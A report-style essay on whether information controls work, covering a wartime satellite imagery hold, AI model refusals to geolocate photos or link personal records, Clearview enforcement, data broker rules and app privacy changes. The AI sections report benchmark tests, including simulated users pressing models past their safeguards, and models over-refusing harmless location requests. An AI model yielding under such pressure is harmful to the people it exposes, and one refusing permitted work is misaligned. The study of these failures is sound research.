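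Lair guesses that embarrassment drove the indefinite hold, because open sources had revealed things about the war that officials would rather have kept quiet. Bill Greer of Common Space suspects the same. The restrictions did cover Gaza and southern Lebanon, where US forces are not officially stationed, as Abdel-Ghani (2026) notes in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*. But Planet referred to allied personnel in its notice, and Israeli troops were in both places, so the pattern fits either motive, avoiding embarrassment or protecting troops. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs the Yale lab that monitored El Fasher, sees the limits as "business as usual", except that this time the public knew about them.

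### Other suppliers

Attacks on US bases continued during the hold. In mid-March, while Planet was delaying its pictures by 14 days, Iran's own satellite photographed Prince Sultan Air Base around the time of the attack there. Nobody knows how many more attacks Iran would have made if it had also had Planet's pictures, or how much more effective they would have been. But CJR found no sign that Iran had been using American pictures, and if it wasn't, holding them back gained nothing.

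Kevin O'Connell observed that Chinese and other competitors soon offered pictures of the same places, which matters more for buyers without their own satellite. The smallest order for a new 30 cm picture from Vantor is $812.50 at LandInfo, while the smallest from China's SuperView NEO-1 is $2,500 on the EOS list. These reseller prices suggest that switching adds about $1,700 to the smallest order, which an armed group that can afford a guided missile can also afford.

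A buyer who can try many suppliers is hard to stop, even if each supplier usually refuses. If each of the twelve companies that NOAA counted in 2020 independently refused nine suspicious orders in ten, a buyer who tried all twelve would still have a 72% chance of getting a picture. In practice, one government can press several companies at once, so refusals are not independent and a determined campaign is more effective than this calculation implies. Washington seems to have understood this, since it went to the American companies, then sanctioned Chinese ones, and then went to the European Union.

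On 8 May the United States sanctioned The Earth Eye, Chang Guang and MizarVision. The sanctions freeze the companies' US assets and bar Americans from doing business with them, which does little harm to a firm whose main customers are Chinese. According to the State Department, Chang Guang supplied the Houthis and Iran even after the United States had accused it of supplying Wagner. Iran also reportedly obtained sharp images from Chinese companies before the July attack in Jordan, but the delivery dates aren't public, so it's unclear whether the trade continued after the sanctions. Sanctions may do more to deter Western resellers.

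A hold on imagery by US companies therefore most hinders attackers with little money, no state sponsor and no Chinese supplier. Some armed groups fit that description, but Iran doesn't, and its allied militias do only if Iran doesn't share what it has.

### What investigators lost

Journalists also switched suppliers, with less success. According to CJR, they bought images from resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany, and from Airbus, which charges in the low hundreds of dollars for each. They used free images from the Sentinel satellites to show the destruction of towns in southern Lebanon, tankers that were probably loading off Iran's main oil terminal, and a suspected oil spill nearby. Chris Osieck and colleagues studied Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran for New Lines Magazine, using weather satellite data to model the smoke plumes and wind and matching the results to videos.

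Joseph Clark of The Economist thinks careful analysis of low-resolution images can sometimes replace sharp ones, with the advantage of more frequent coverage. Columbro (2026), in *Se si spengono i satelliti*, reports Clark's examples of where it can't, such as the killings at El Fasher and the counting of people at aid points in Gaza. The objects that the Yale lab saw at El Fasher were at most a fifth as long as one Sentinel-2 pixel, so no processing of Sentinel-2 images can recover their shape.

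Reporters told CJR they would have used Planet's pictures for stories on weapons, troop positions and unreported damage to US equipment. Bellingcat's Logan Williams had used them to follow ships carrying stolen grain, which often hide or fake their AIS positions. That work needs frequent pictures detailed enough to tell one ship from another. According to Abdel-Ghani's summary of the New York Times report, researchers without sharp pictures also struggle to identify what a destroyed building was and which weapon hit it, to monitor Iran's nuclear programme and to judge what displaced people need. Some of these losses are permanent. A picture released months later can still help a war-crimes court, but it comes too late for an aid agency deciding where to send water.

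The hold on satellite imagery was meant to keep information from Iran, but it left Iran as a main source of information about the war. The Washington Post had to start its count of damage to US bases from pictures that Iran had released.

Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* argues that some people can still see when one company delays its images, but that selective limits on access have consequences. The people who lose access have small budgets and no satellites, and are reluctant to buy from sanctioned companies, which describes newsrooms and aid groups better than armies.

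### States that buy their own satellites

Restrictions also give other governments a reason not to depend on American companies. After the 2025 cut in Ukraine's access, Vantor and similar firms saw more interest from governments that wanted their own imaging systems, according to CJR. In June 2026, European officials approved the performance requirements for an autonomous security Earth-observation programme, as Aviation Week's *European Earth Observation Requirements Sign-Off Could Spur Extra Cash* reports.

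The Gulf is the best place to test this. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, lists what the region's governments and their partners own:

| Country | Satellites |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Five radar satellites with a resolution of 25 cm, in full operation since 9 June 2026 |
| Turkey | Göktürk-1 at 0.7 m, Göktürk-2 at 2.5 m and one other sharper than 1 m |
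| Pakistan | Five satellites launched between January 2025 and April 2026, one of them radar |
| Saudi Arabia | Two of its own from 2018; a state-backed company founded in 2024 has nothing comparable in orbit |

Most of these satellites were already in orbit before the war, so the 2026 restrictions can't have prompted their launch. A more plausible effect is the defence agreement that Saudi Arabia signed with Turkey and Pakistan on 7 August, which connected it to two countries with working military satellites. Kelevitch broadly agrees, but points out that the Saudis passed over the UAE, which is nearer and has sharper radar satellites, because of political rivalry.

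These countries did not become independent either. The Emirates built their satellites with ICEYE, so they rely on a company subject to Finnish and EU export rules. China launched all of Pakistan's satellites, and European firms built Turkey's sharpest. Kelevitch concludes that the buyers replaced dependence on Washington with dependence on someone else. The change still matters in day-to-day use, because the Emirates now decide where their satellites point and no American official can switch them off.

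Each such satellite weakens the next American hold, since its owner can photograph a US base and share or sell the images. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, had already recommended in *Eyes Wide Open* that the United States keep rules allowing companies to sell world-leading imagery, and buy more of it. There is little sign yet that the 2026 hold cost American companies business. Planet's share price rose more than 16% around the April announcement, which Kruczek attributes to investors expecting more government work. Any loss of customers to foreign suppliers would show up later, as contracts come up for renewal.

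### Dispersal and decoys

Armed forces can also make the pictures less useful by moving more often. In the formula above, the chance that a target is still there depends on the delay divided by the length of the stay, so halving the stay does as much as doubling the delay. A shorter stay also reduces the usefulness of pictures from every satellite, including Iran's own, while a longer delay affects only the companies that agree to it.

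Suppose Iran can act on a picture 12 hours after its own satellite takes it. The chance that an aircraft in the picture is still at the base is 88% if aircraft stay there for four days on average, and 37% if they stay for 12 hours on average. Holding back Planet's pictures would not change either figure, because Iran would be using its own.

Moving forces around has limits. Refuelling aircraft need long runways, large fuel supplies and guards, and only a limited number of airfields in range have them. A military that spreads its aircraft over ten bases must also spread its missile defences or leave some bases without any. Headquarters and large fixed radars can't move, so the alternatives are thicker walls and more interceptors. Dispersal can also endanger civilians if troops leave a base for hotels or residential neighbourhoods.

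Decoys make an attacker waste weapons. If a base has n real aircraft and m copies that he can't tell apart, and he has w accurate missiles, he should expect to hit

w × n / (n + m)

real aircraft. With 12 missiles and 20 aircraft, 20 good decoys cut the expected loss from 12 to 6. Ukraine has done this with wooden copies of its HIMARS rocket launchers. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post in 2022 that the copies had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles in a few weeks, though the claim comes from the side that built them.

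A decoy has to fool the sensor the attacker uses. A painted outline of a jet may pass for a real one in a single blurry picture, but it casts no shadow. An inflatable jet casts a shadow but returns a weak radar echo unless the builders add metal. The defender also has to move decoys now and then, because a jet that stays in the same place in a month of pictures looks suspicious, and frequent pictures make this easier to notice. Automatic labelling may help the defender, because a program that marks everything shaped like an aircraft, used by a buyer who has no analyst to question it, is easier to deceive than a trained person.

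Decoys also deceive investigators. וולמן (2026), in *לא רק טילים ומטוסים*, describes dummy targets and AI-altered satellite images in the Iran war as parts of one deception campaign. A reporter who counts burnt aircraft in satellite images may be counting plywood decoys, and the army that built them has no reason to correct the figure while the war lasts.

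## Whether limits on AI models and personal data work

Satellite companies could hold back pictures of the Gulf because few firms can take them. Nobody can withhold the photographs, posts and phone records that lead to a private person in the same way, because thousands of websites and companies already have copies. Governments and companies have instead put controls on the AI models that interpret this material, the face search services built from it, and the trade in the records. It is usually much easier to show that someone has adopted one of these controls than to show that it has protected anybody.

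### What AI companies forbid

Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, customers may not build face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, identify people remotely in public places in real time, or profile people by their behaviour or biometric data. A general clause forbids compiling someone's private information without authorisation. None of the listed bans mentions working out where a photograph was taken. Police forces, intelligence agencies and businesses that resell access to the models need OpenAI's prior approval.

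Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* sets more specific rules for agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on the web by themselves. Customers may not use them to track people's movements or online activity without notice or consent, or to operate face recognition software or websites. The face recognition rule would cover an agent that searched PimEyes, the service the Harvard students' glasses used. For police work, Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* keeps the limits on surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring but allows back-office tasks.

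The companies enforce these rules themselves. They train the model to refuse some requests, and they monitor customers' activity for abuse and close accounts. A refusal can prevent harm, but companies usually close an account after some of the harm has happened.

### How often models refuse to locate a photograph

Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, asked 14 models where each of 1,200 real photographs was taken. Most of the photographs contained something sensitive, such as a bystander, a child or a protest. Human annotators first decided whether a model should decline to locate each picture, name only the country or city, or give the exact place. They agreed fairly well, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

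| Model | Too precise | Not precise enough | Gave a location when it should have declined | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.6% | 7.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6% | 6.9% | 86.0% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.5% | 22.0% | 54.5% | 16.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 39.2% | 20.4% | 10.1% |

No model was both careful and useful. Claude Sonnet 4 protected far more people than GPT-5, but it also withheld locations that the annotators thought harmless, such as landmarks. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the annotators most often, on 49.7% of the photographs, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Yang and colleagues think that smaller models such as GPT-4.1-mini decline more often because they are less sure of the answer, so some of the caution may not come from safeguards.

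The researchers also imitated users determined to get past the safeguards. GPT-5 then gave too much detail for 61.1% of the pictures, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 9.6%, slightly less than before. Firm refusals are therefore technically possible, at least for a company willing to accept some customer frustration. A later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, kept much of this caution and answered 29% of explicit requests for coordinates in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

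### What refusals cost journalists

None of these tests varied who was asking. The "not precise enough" column is the closest measure of how much the limits hinder honest users, and it probably understates the problem for investigators. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a model places a protest at Ukraine's parliament building in Kyiv. The researchers count this as a failure because the location could expose the protesters, but a fact-checker might need it to check whether the protest took place in Kyiv. A model that followed the annotators perfectly would still refuse that fact-checker, and the refusal would not count as an error.

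Asking users who they are doesn't separate reporters from stalkers, because a stalker can claim to be a reporter. A company could approve newsrooms individually, as OpenAI does with government customers, but that would suit large broadcasters better than freelance investigators or local volunteers.

A better-calibrated model would at least refuse fewer harmless requests. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, tried to build one from small downloadable models. While a model reads a picture and a question, it computes a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists separately for pictures it should decline to locate, pictures that called for a city or country, and pictures that called for an exact place. The three averages lay roughly in order along one direction, a, so they could give any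 new picture a score

u = (h − h̄) · a,

where h̄ is the average list for all the pictures. Two cut-off points on this score sort pictures into the three levels. If the score calls for caution, the program adds a fixed set of numbers that pushes the answer towards less detail. If the score calls for an exact place, it pushes the other way.

A correction to Qwen3.5-4B, a small Chinese model, cut the share of over-precise answers from 43.6% to 30.7%, while the share of under-precise answers rose only from 9.1% to 10.8%. Agreement with the annotators rose from 47.3% to 58.5%. Writing a privacy policy into the model's instructions had raised it only to 48.8%. Even before the correction, a simple calculation on the model's internal numbers picked the right level of precision more often than the model's own answers did, so the model contained some of the relevant information but its answers didn't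 reflect it. The corrected model still disagreed with the annotators on about two pictures in five, and whoever runs the model decides whether to add the correction.

### After a model can be downloaded

Refusals differ even more when the task is to link evidence to a person. For *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) invented 40 people, each with ten images and a written description, and asked models to connect faces, documents and personal details. GPT-5 refused 45.6% of these tasks and got 46% of the full set right. When it answered, it was right 91% of the time, so its low score came more from refusals than from inability. Qwen3-VL-8B, which anyone can download, refused 0.51% of the tasks and scored 87%.

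GPT-5's refusals also depended on factors unrelated to privacy. It refused about 30% of the tasks when set to reason briefly and 68% when set to reason at length. At the middle setting, it refused 56% of the Chinese questions and 43% of the English ones. A company that tests its safeguards only in English could easily misjudge them.

The benchmark gives the models all the evidence, so it measures how well they connect records, not how well they find them. But a stalker or a police analyst would otherwise connect records by hand, and doing it doesn't take a large model. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 87.1%, and a version eight times its size scored 87.4%. The smaller model is about four billion numbers, which take up roughly 4 GB at one byte each, so it can run on an ordinary laptop.

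Larger models have a greater advantage in locating photographs, but in Anthropic's test on Flickr pictures, the downloadable Kimi K3 placed about 70% as many within 1 km of where they were taken as the best closed model did. Its users would keep that ability even if every closed model refused every request. Running a model that large requires expensive hardware or a hosting company, which can set its own rules. But the developer can't see what people do with a downloaded copy, cut off their access or recall it.

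Refusals by closed models are therefore likely to work best against people who act on impulse and use the chatbot already on their phone. That group may include many stalkers, but it doesn't include intelligence services or companies that sell surveillance tools.

### Accounts that companies have closed

The companies' own reports show the same limit. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used its models to write sales descriptions and correct code for a social media monitoring tool. The users claimed the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services. OpenAI's investigators believed the tool ran on Llama, a downloadable model from Meta, so the ban did not disable it.

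In October 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of Uyghurs' movements. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described someone who used Claude to turn stolen browser data into profiles of the victims.

These cases show that companies can catch people who use their models for surveillance, but not how often they do, because companies choose which cases to publish and can't count the users they missed. They are probably better at detecting large operations, which send many similar requests, than someone who asks once about one photograph of a former partner and leaves almost no pattern.

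### Clearview: an order obeyed and fines ignored

Clearview AI, the US company that copies faces from the web, has drawn more enforcement than any other face search firm, and the results differ sharply between countries.

| Authority | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois court, 2022 | Ban on most private access; opt-out for Illinois residents | Only government agencies and their contractors remain as customers |
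| France, 2022–23 | €20 million fine, then a further penalty | Unpaid, according to campaigners |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | £7.5 million fine and an enforcement notice | Still in court in October 2026 |
| Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million fine and four orders | Unpaid, according to campaigners |
| US class action, 2025 | Payment equal to a 23% stake in the company | Appeals court cancelled the approval in July 2026 |

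The clearest success is the settlement the American Civil Liberties Union won against Clearview AI in Illinois. Clearview once sold to private companies that wanted to identify people in security footage. Since the settlement, if not earlier, its only customers have been federal and state agencies and their contractors, according to *In re Clearview AI* (2026), a ruling by the Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court. An American court can enforce such a settlement against an American company by punishing it for contempt and seizing its assets. But the settlement left the database in place and police free to search it.

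European regulators have little leverage over Clearview AI. Four EU countries have fined it a total of nearly €100 million, according to *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025), a Reuters report published in The Star. The privacy group noyb says that Clearview ignores the fines and bans. In May 2023, France's regulator announced a further penalty of €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying an order to stop collecting pictures of people in France and delete those it held. The Dutch orders, as described by the EDPB, the EU's board of data protection regulators, also carry further penalties if Clearview doesn't end its violations. These penalties would be as hard to collect as the original fines if the company has no office or assets in Europe.

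The size of Clearview's database is a better test of whether limits on personal data work than the fines against the company. Clearview had about 3 billion pictures when the New York Times exposed it in January 2020, and it now claims more than 60 billion. Nobody knows how many it would have collected without the fines, but a twentyfold increase suggests they were not a strong deterrent.

Britain's case against Clearview has mainly been about jurisdiction. The Information Commissioner fined the company in May 2022, and a tribunal overturned the decision the next year. A higher tribunal largely sided with the regulator in October 2025, then allowed Clearview to appeal (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. The campaign group Privacy International argues that serving foreign police forces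 doesn't exempt a company from British data protection law (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026). Clearview denies that its technology monitors people's behaviour, and says that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026). If so, deletion threatens it far more than a fine does. A stored face doesn't show a person's nationality, so the company may have no reliable way to remove only British residents.

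noyb has tried another route. In October 2025 it filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. A company can ignore a fine from a country where it owns nothing, but a manager with a criminal case in Austria would have to think about where to travel. The complaint is a test of that idea and hasn't yet shown that it works.

The American class action against Clearview nearly gave the people in its database a financial interest in the company's success. Clearview had too little cash for a large settlement, so the lawyers agreed on a payment equal to a 23% stake, due if the company went public or was up for sale. A court-appointed official could demand 17% of revenue instead. Illinois residents would have received ten shares of the payment each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. None of the eight original class representatives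 agreed to the deal.

The appeals court cancelled the approval because nobody represented the people who would get one share. It did not object that the deal put no limits on Clearview's conduct. It reasoned that Clearview was unlikely to give up its business model without a trial, and that a trial might have used up its money. A group of US states had asked for at least an opt-out open to everyone in the country, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

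Illinois's biometric privacy law, the main source of pressure on such companies in the United States, has become weaker. Another Seventh Circuit ruling limits each person to one award, however many times a company scanned them, even in cases already under way when the state changed the law in 2024, according to the law firm Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). The basic award for a negligent violation is $1,000, so a company that negligently scanned 40 photographs of one resident could owe that person $1,000 instead of $40,000.

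### The European ban on face scraping

The EU AI Act's ban on indiscriminate face scraping has applied since February 2025, and it covers images from security-camera footage as well as from the internet. National authorities enforce it and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. AI suppliers have passed the rule on to their customers, as OpenAI does in *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements*.

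European regulators had already found Clearview's database illegal under older data protection law, so the Act raises the possible fine without making it easier to collect. The Act should have more effect on companies that have offices or customers in Europe and would otherwise consider building such a database. The ban also covers only faces. *Nowhere to Hide?*, a report from Privacy International and several universities on AI that works out where photographs were taken, finds gaps in the law on who is accountable for that ability.

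### Opting out of face search

When a person opts out, the face search company has to keep a record of their face and compare it with every new picture to leave them out of its results, so the person must trust the company with that record. The company also has to choose how closely a picture must match. A strict threshold misses pictures of the person from unusual angles, while a loose one also hides strangers who look similar.

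Suppose 20 pictures of someone are online and the filter catches 95% of such pictures. On average it misses one, and the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. One missed picture on a page with the person's name is enough to identify them. The real risk could be lower, because misses are likely to cluster among old or blurred pictures, which may also be harder for a searcher to match.

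The New York Times reported in 2022 on a woman who had opted out of PimEyes and later found more pictures of herself in its results. The owner of PimEyes advised people to submit several requests with different photographs. An opt-out also protects only people who know that the service exists, and people photographed by a stranger on a train rarely do.

### Selling Americans' records abroad

The Federal Trade Commission enforces the 2024 law that bars data brokers from passing Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A Justice Department rule that followed in April 2025 adds Cuba and Venezuela and covers any company, not just brokers. It forbids selling those countries precise location data from more than 1,000 US devices, with no minimum for data from listed military and government sites. Sellers must also make other foreign buyers promise not to resell the data to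 those countries.

Foreign buyers can still get around the limits on data sales by using an intermediary that looks legitimate. In 2023, before either measure existed, researchers at Duke University bought records of US military personnel's names, home addresses and health conditions from brokers for as little as 12 cents each. Some brokers sold to them through an Asian web address with little checking. The new rules make such a sale illegal if the buyer belongs to a listed country, but they depend on the broker finding out who the buyer really is. A foreign intelligence service can hide this by setting up a company in a friendly country.

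No published study shows whether sales to these countries have fallen. The rules also protect only Americans. In 2024, reporters obtained German phone records from a US broker, and the rules would largely not cover a similar sale.

### California's deletion system

California has gone furthest in removing data. Since 1 January 2026, residents have been able to file a single deletion request that goes to all of the more than 500 registered data brokers. Since 1 August, brokers have had to collect these requests at least every 45 days and delete the matching records. The state's privacy agency can fine a broker $200 per request for each day of delay. A broker that ignored 100,000 requests could be fined $20 million a day, a far stronger incentive to comply than most privacy laws provide.

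Deletion requests are hard to match to location brokers' records, which usually lack a name. The state lets residents submit their phone's advertising identifier, but if someone leaves it out, one broker may delete their address while another keeps the record of their movements. The law also exempts public records, such as property registers, and data that a company collects directly from its own customers, so a phone trail that isn't deleted can still be linked to a name.

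The requirement that brokers act on the requests is only four months old, and the first compulsory outside audits are due in 2028. People are using the system and the penalty is strong, but so far there is no measured effect on how easily someone can find a Californian.

### Slow punishment

American and European penalties for misusing location data usually arrive years after the data has spread. In 2018 the press revealed that phone companies had sold access to customers' locations, which reached bounty hunters and others. The coverage led the companies to promise to stop, and they had largely done so by 2019. The Federal Communications Commission fined them in 2024. According to Techdirt, a US technology news site, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the commission in June 2026, in a case over the fines on AT&T and Verizon.

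European enforcement is slower still. Ireland's regulator, which supervises many of the largest technology companies, has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable. In September 2026 the regulator fined Google €403 million over its handling of location data, which European consumer groups had complained about in 2018, and gave it six months to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ireland’s data watchdog has fined Google €403M over location data*).

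Companies often alter products while they appeal, so an unpaid fine doesn't prove that nothing changed. But a penalty can't retrieve copies that others already have. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission proposed to bar the location broker Gravy Analytics from selling sensitive data. The next month hackers said they had stolen a large quantity of its location records.

These controls do least for people who mainly fear the state, because governments can still buy the data and tools. A leaked document from July 2026, on which Techdirt comments, shows that US immigration officers have access to phone location data and face recognition apps. Clearview's remaining customers are government agencies, and OpenAI can approve police and intelligence uses that it forbids to everyone else.

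### Hiding an aircraft

US aircraft owners can ask the Federal Aviation Administration to limit the display of their flights, and websites that take the agency's data feed must then hide the aircraft. The aircraft's signal is still public, however, and ADS-B Exchange, which relies on volunteers' receivers, shows it anyway. Owners can also get a temporary identification code that isn't publicly linked to their name, but it works only in US airspace. Elon Musk's jet used one, and Jack Sweeney, the student who published its movements, kept tracking it. Since March 2025, owners have also been able to ask the agency to withhold their names and addresses from its public register.

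These measures make an owner harder to find by casual search but do little against someone who already follows a particular aircraft. The agency doesn't ask whether an owner is at risk, so a company that runs deportation flights can use the same programme as a family with a stalker. Researchers who count those flights then lose their easiest source.

### Fitness apps after the soldiers

In March 2018, two months after its activity map revealed military bases, Strava stopped showing places where only a few people had exercised and restricted street-level detail to registered users. Polar switched off the map that had exposed some 6,500 people. In August the Pentagon banned the use of location features on phones and fitness trackers in operational areas.

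These changes fixed the particular maps, but people could still be identified through their individual Strava profiles. Le Monde found Secret Service agents this way in 2024. In January 2025 it found crew members at Île Longue, the French nuclear submarine base, whose runs gave clues to when submarines were on patrol. A company can change a shared map for everyone at once, but each user controls their own profile, and new recruits arrive with the settings they chose as civilians. Hiding the start of every run and limiting profiles to friends by default would protect people who never open the settings page. It would also make the app less social, which gives the company a commercial reason not to do it.

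### Removing data, screening users and punishing misuse

The controls leave very different kinds of evidence behind them.

| Control | How it acts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by AI models | Screens requests | Laboratory tests; refusal rates range from under 1% to about 70%, depending on the model and its settings |
| Closing accounts | Punishes misuse | Cases that the companies chose to publish |
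| Illinois order against Clearview | Screens buyers | Outcome: sales to private companies ended |
| European fines on Clearview | Punishes misuse | Outcome: fines unpaid, database larger |
| EU ban on face scraping | Prevents collection | Adoption only |
| Face search opt-outs | Remove results | Individual reports of failure |
| Bans on sales to foreign adversaries | Screen buyers | Adoption only |
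| California's deletion system | Removes data | Adoption only |
| Flight-display limits | Remove results | Outcome: effective on some websites, ineffective on ADS-B Exchange |
| Changes to fitness apps | Remove data | Outcome: old maps fixed, people still exposed through profiles |

Unlike the other limits, removing data works against every searcher, including governments and people with downloaded models. It also hinders investigators, such as those who used soldiers' posts to trace the missile launcher that shot down MH17. Data has to be deleted before it is copied, so deletion protects a person's future address much better than a past one.

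Screening leaves the data available for good uses, but somebody has to judge each user. That is feasible for Clearview, which has a limited number of institutional customers under contract. It is much harder for a chatbot whose provider can't identify its hundreds of millions of users, which is why Claude Sonnet 4 had to withhold so many harmless answers to stop the harmful ones. Screening also fails when a less scrupulous supplier offers something similar, as happened with satellite images.

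Punishing violations burdens honest users less than other limits do, and it works best against companies with assets and a reputation in the country that punishes them. It does little about foreign firms, and it comes too late for someone whose stalker has already found their home. Orders to stop a practice have done more than fines. Clearview, for example, obeyed an American injunction limiting whom it could serve but ignored large European fines.

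Researchers and volunteers could collect most of the missing evidence cheaply and without waiting for a court. Researchers could repeat the Duke purchase under the new rules and count how many brokers still sell the data. Volunteers in California could hire investigators to try to find them before and after their data is deleted. People who opt out of a face search could run the same photographs through it a year later.
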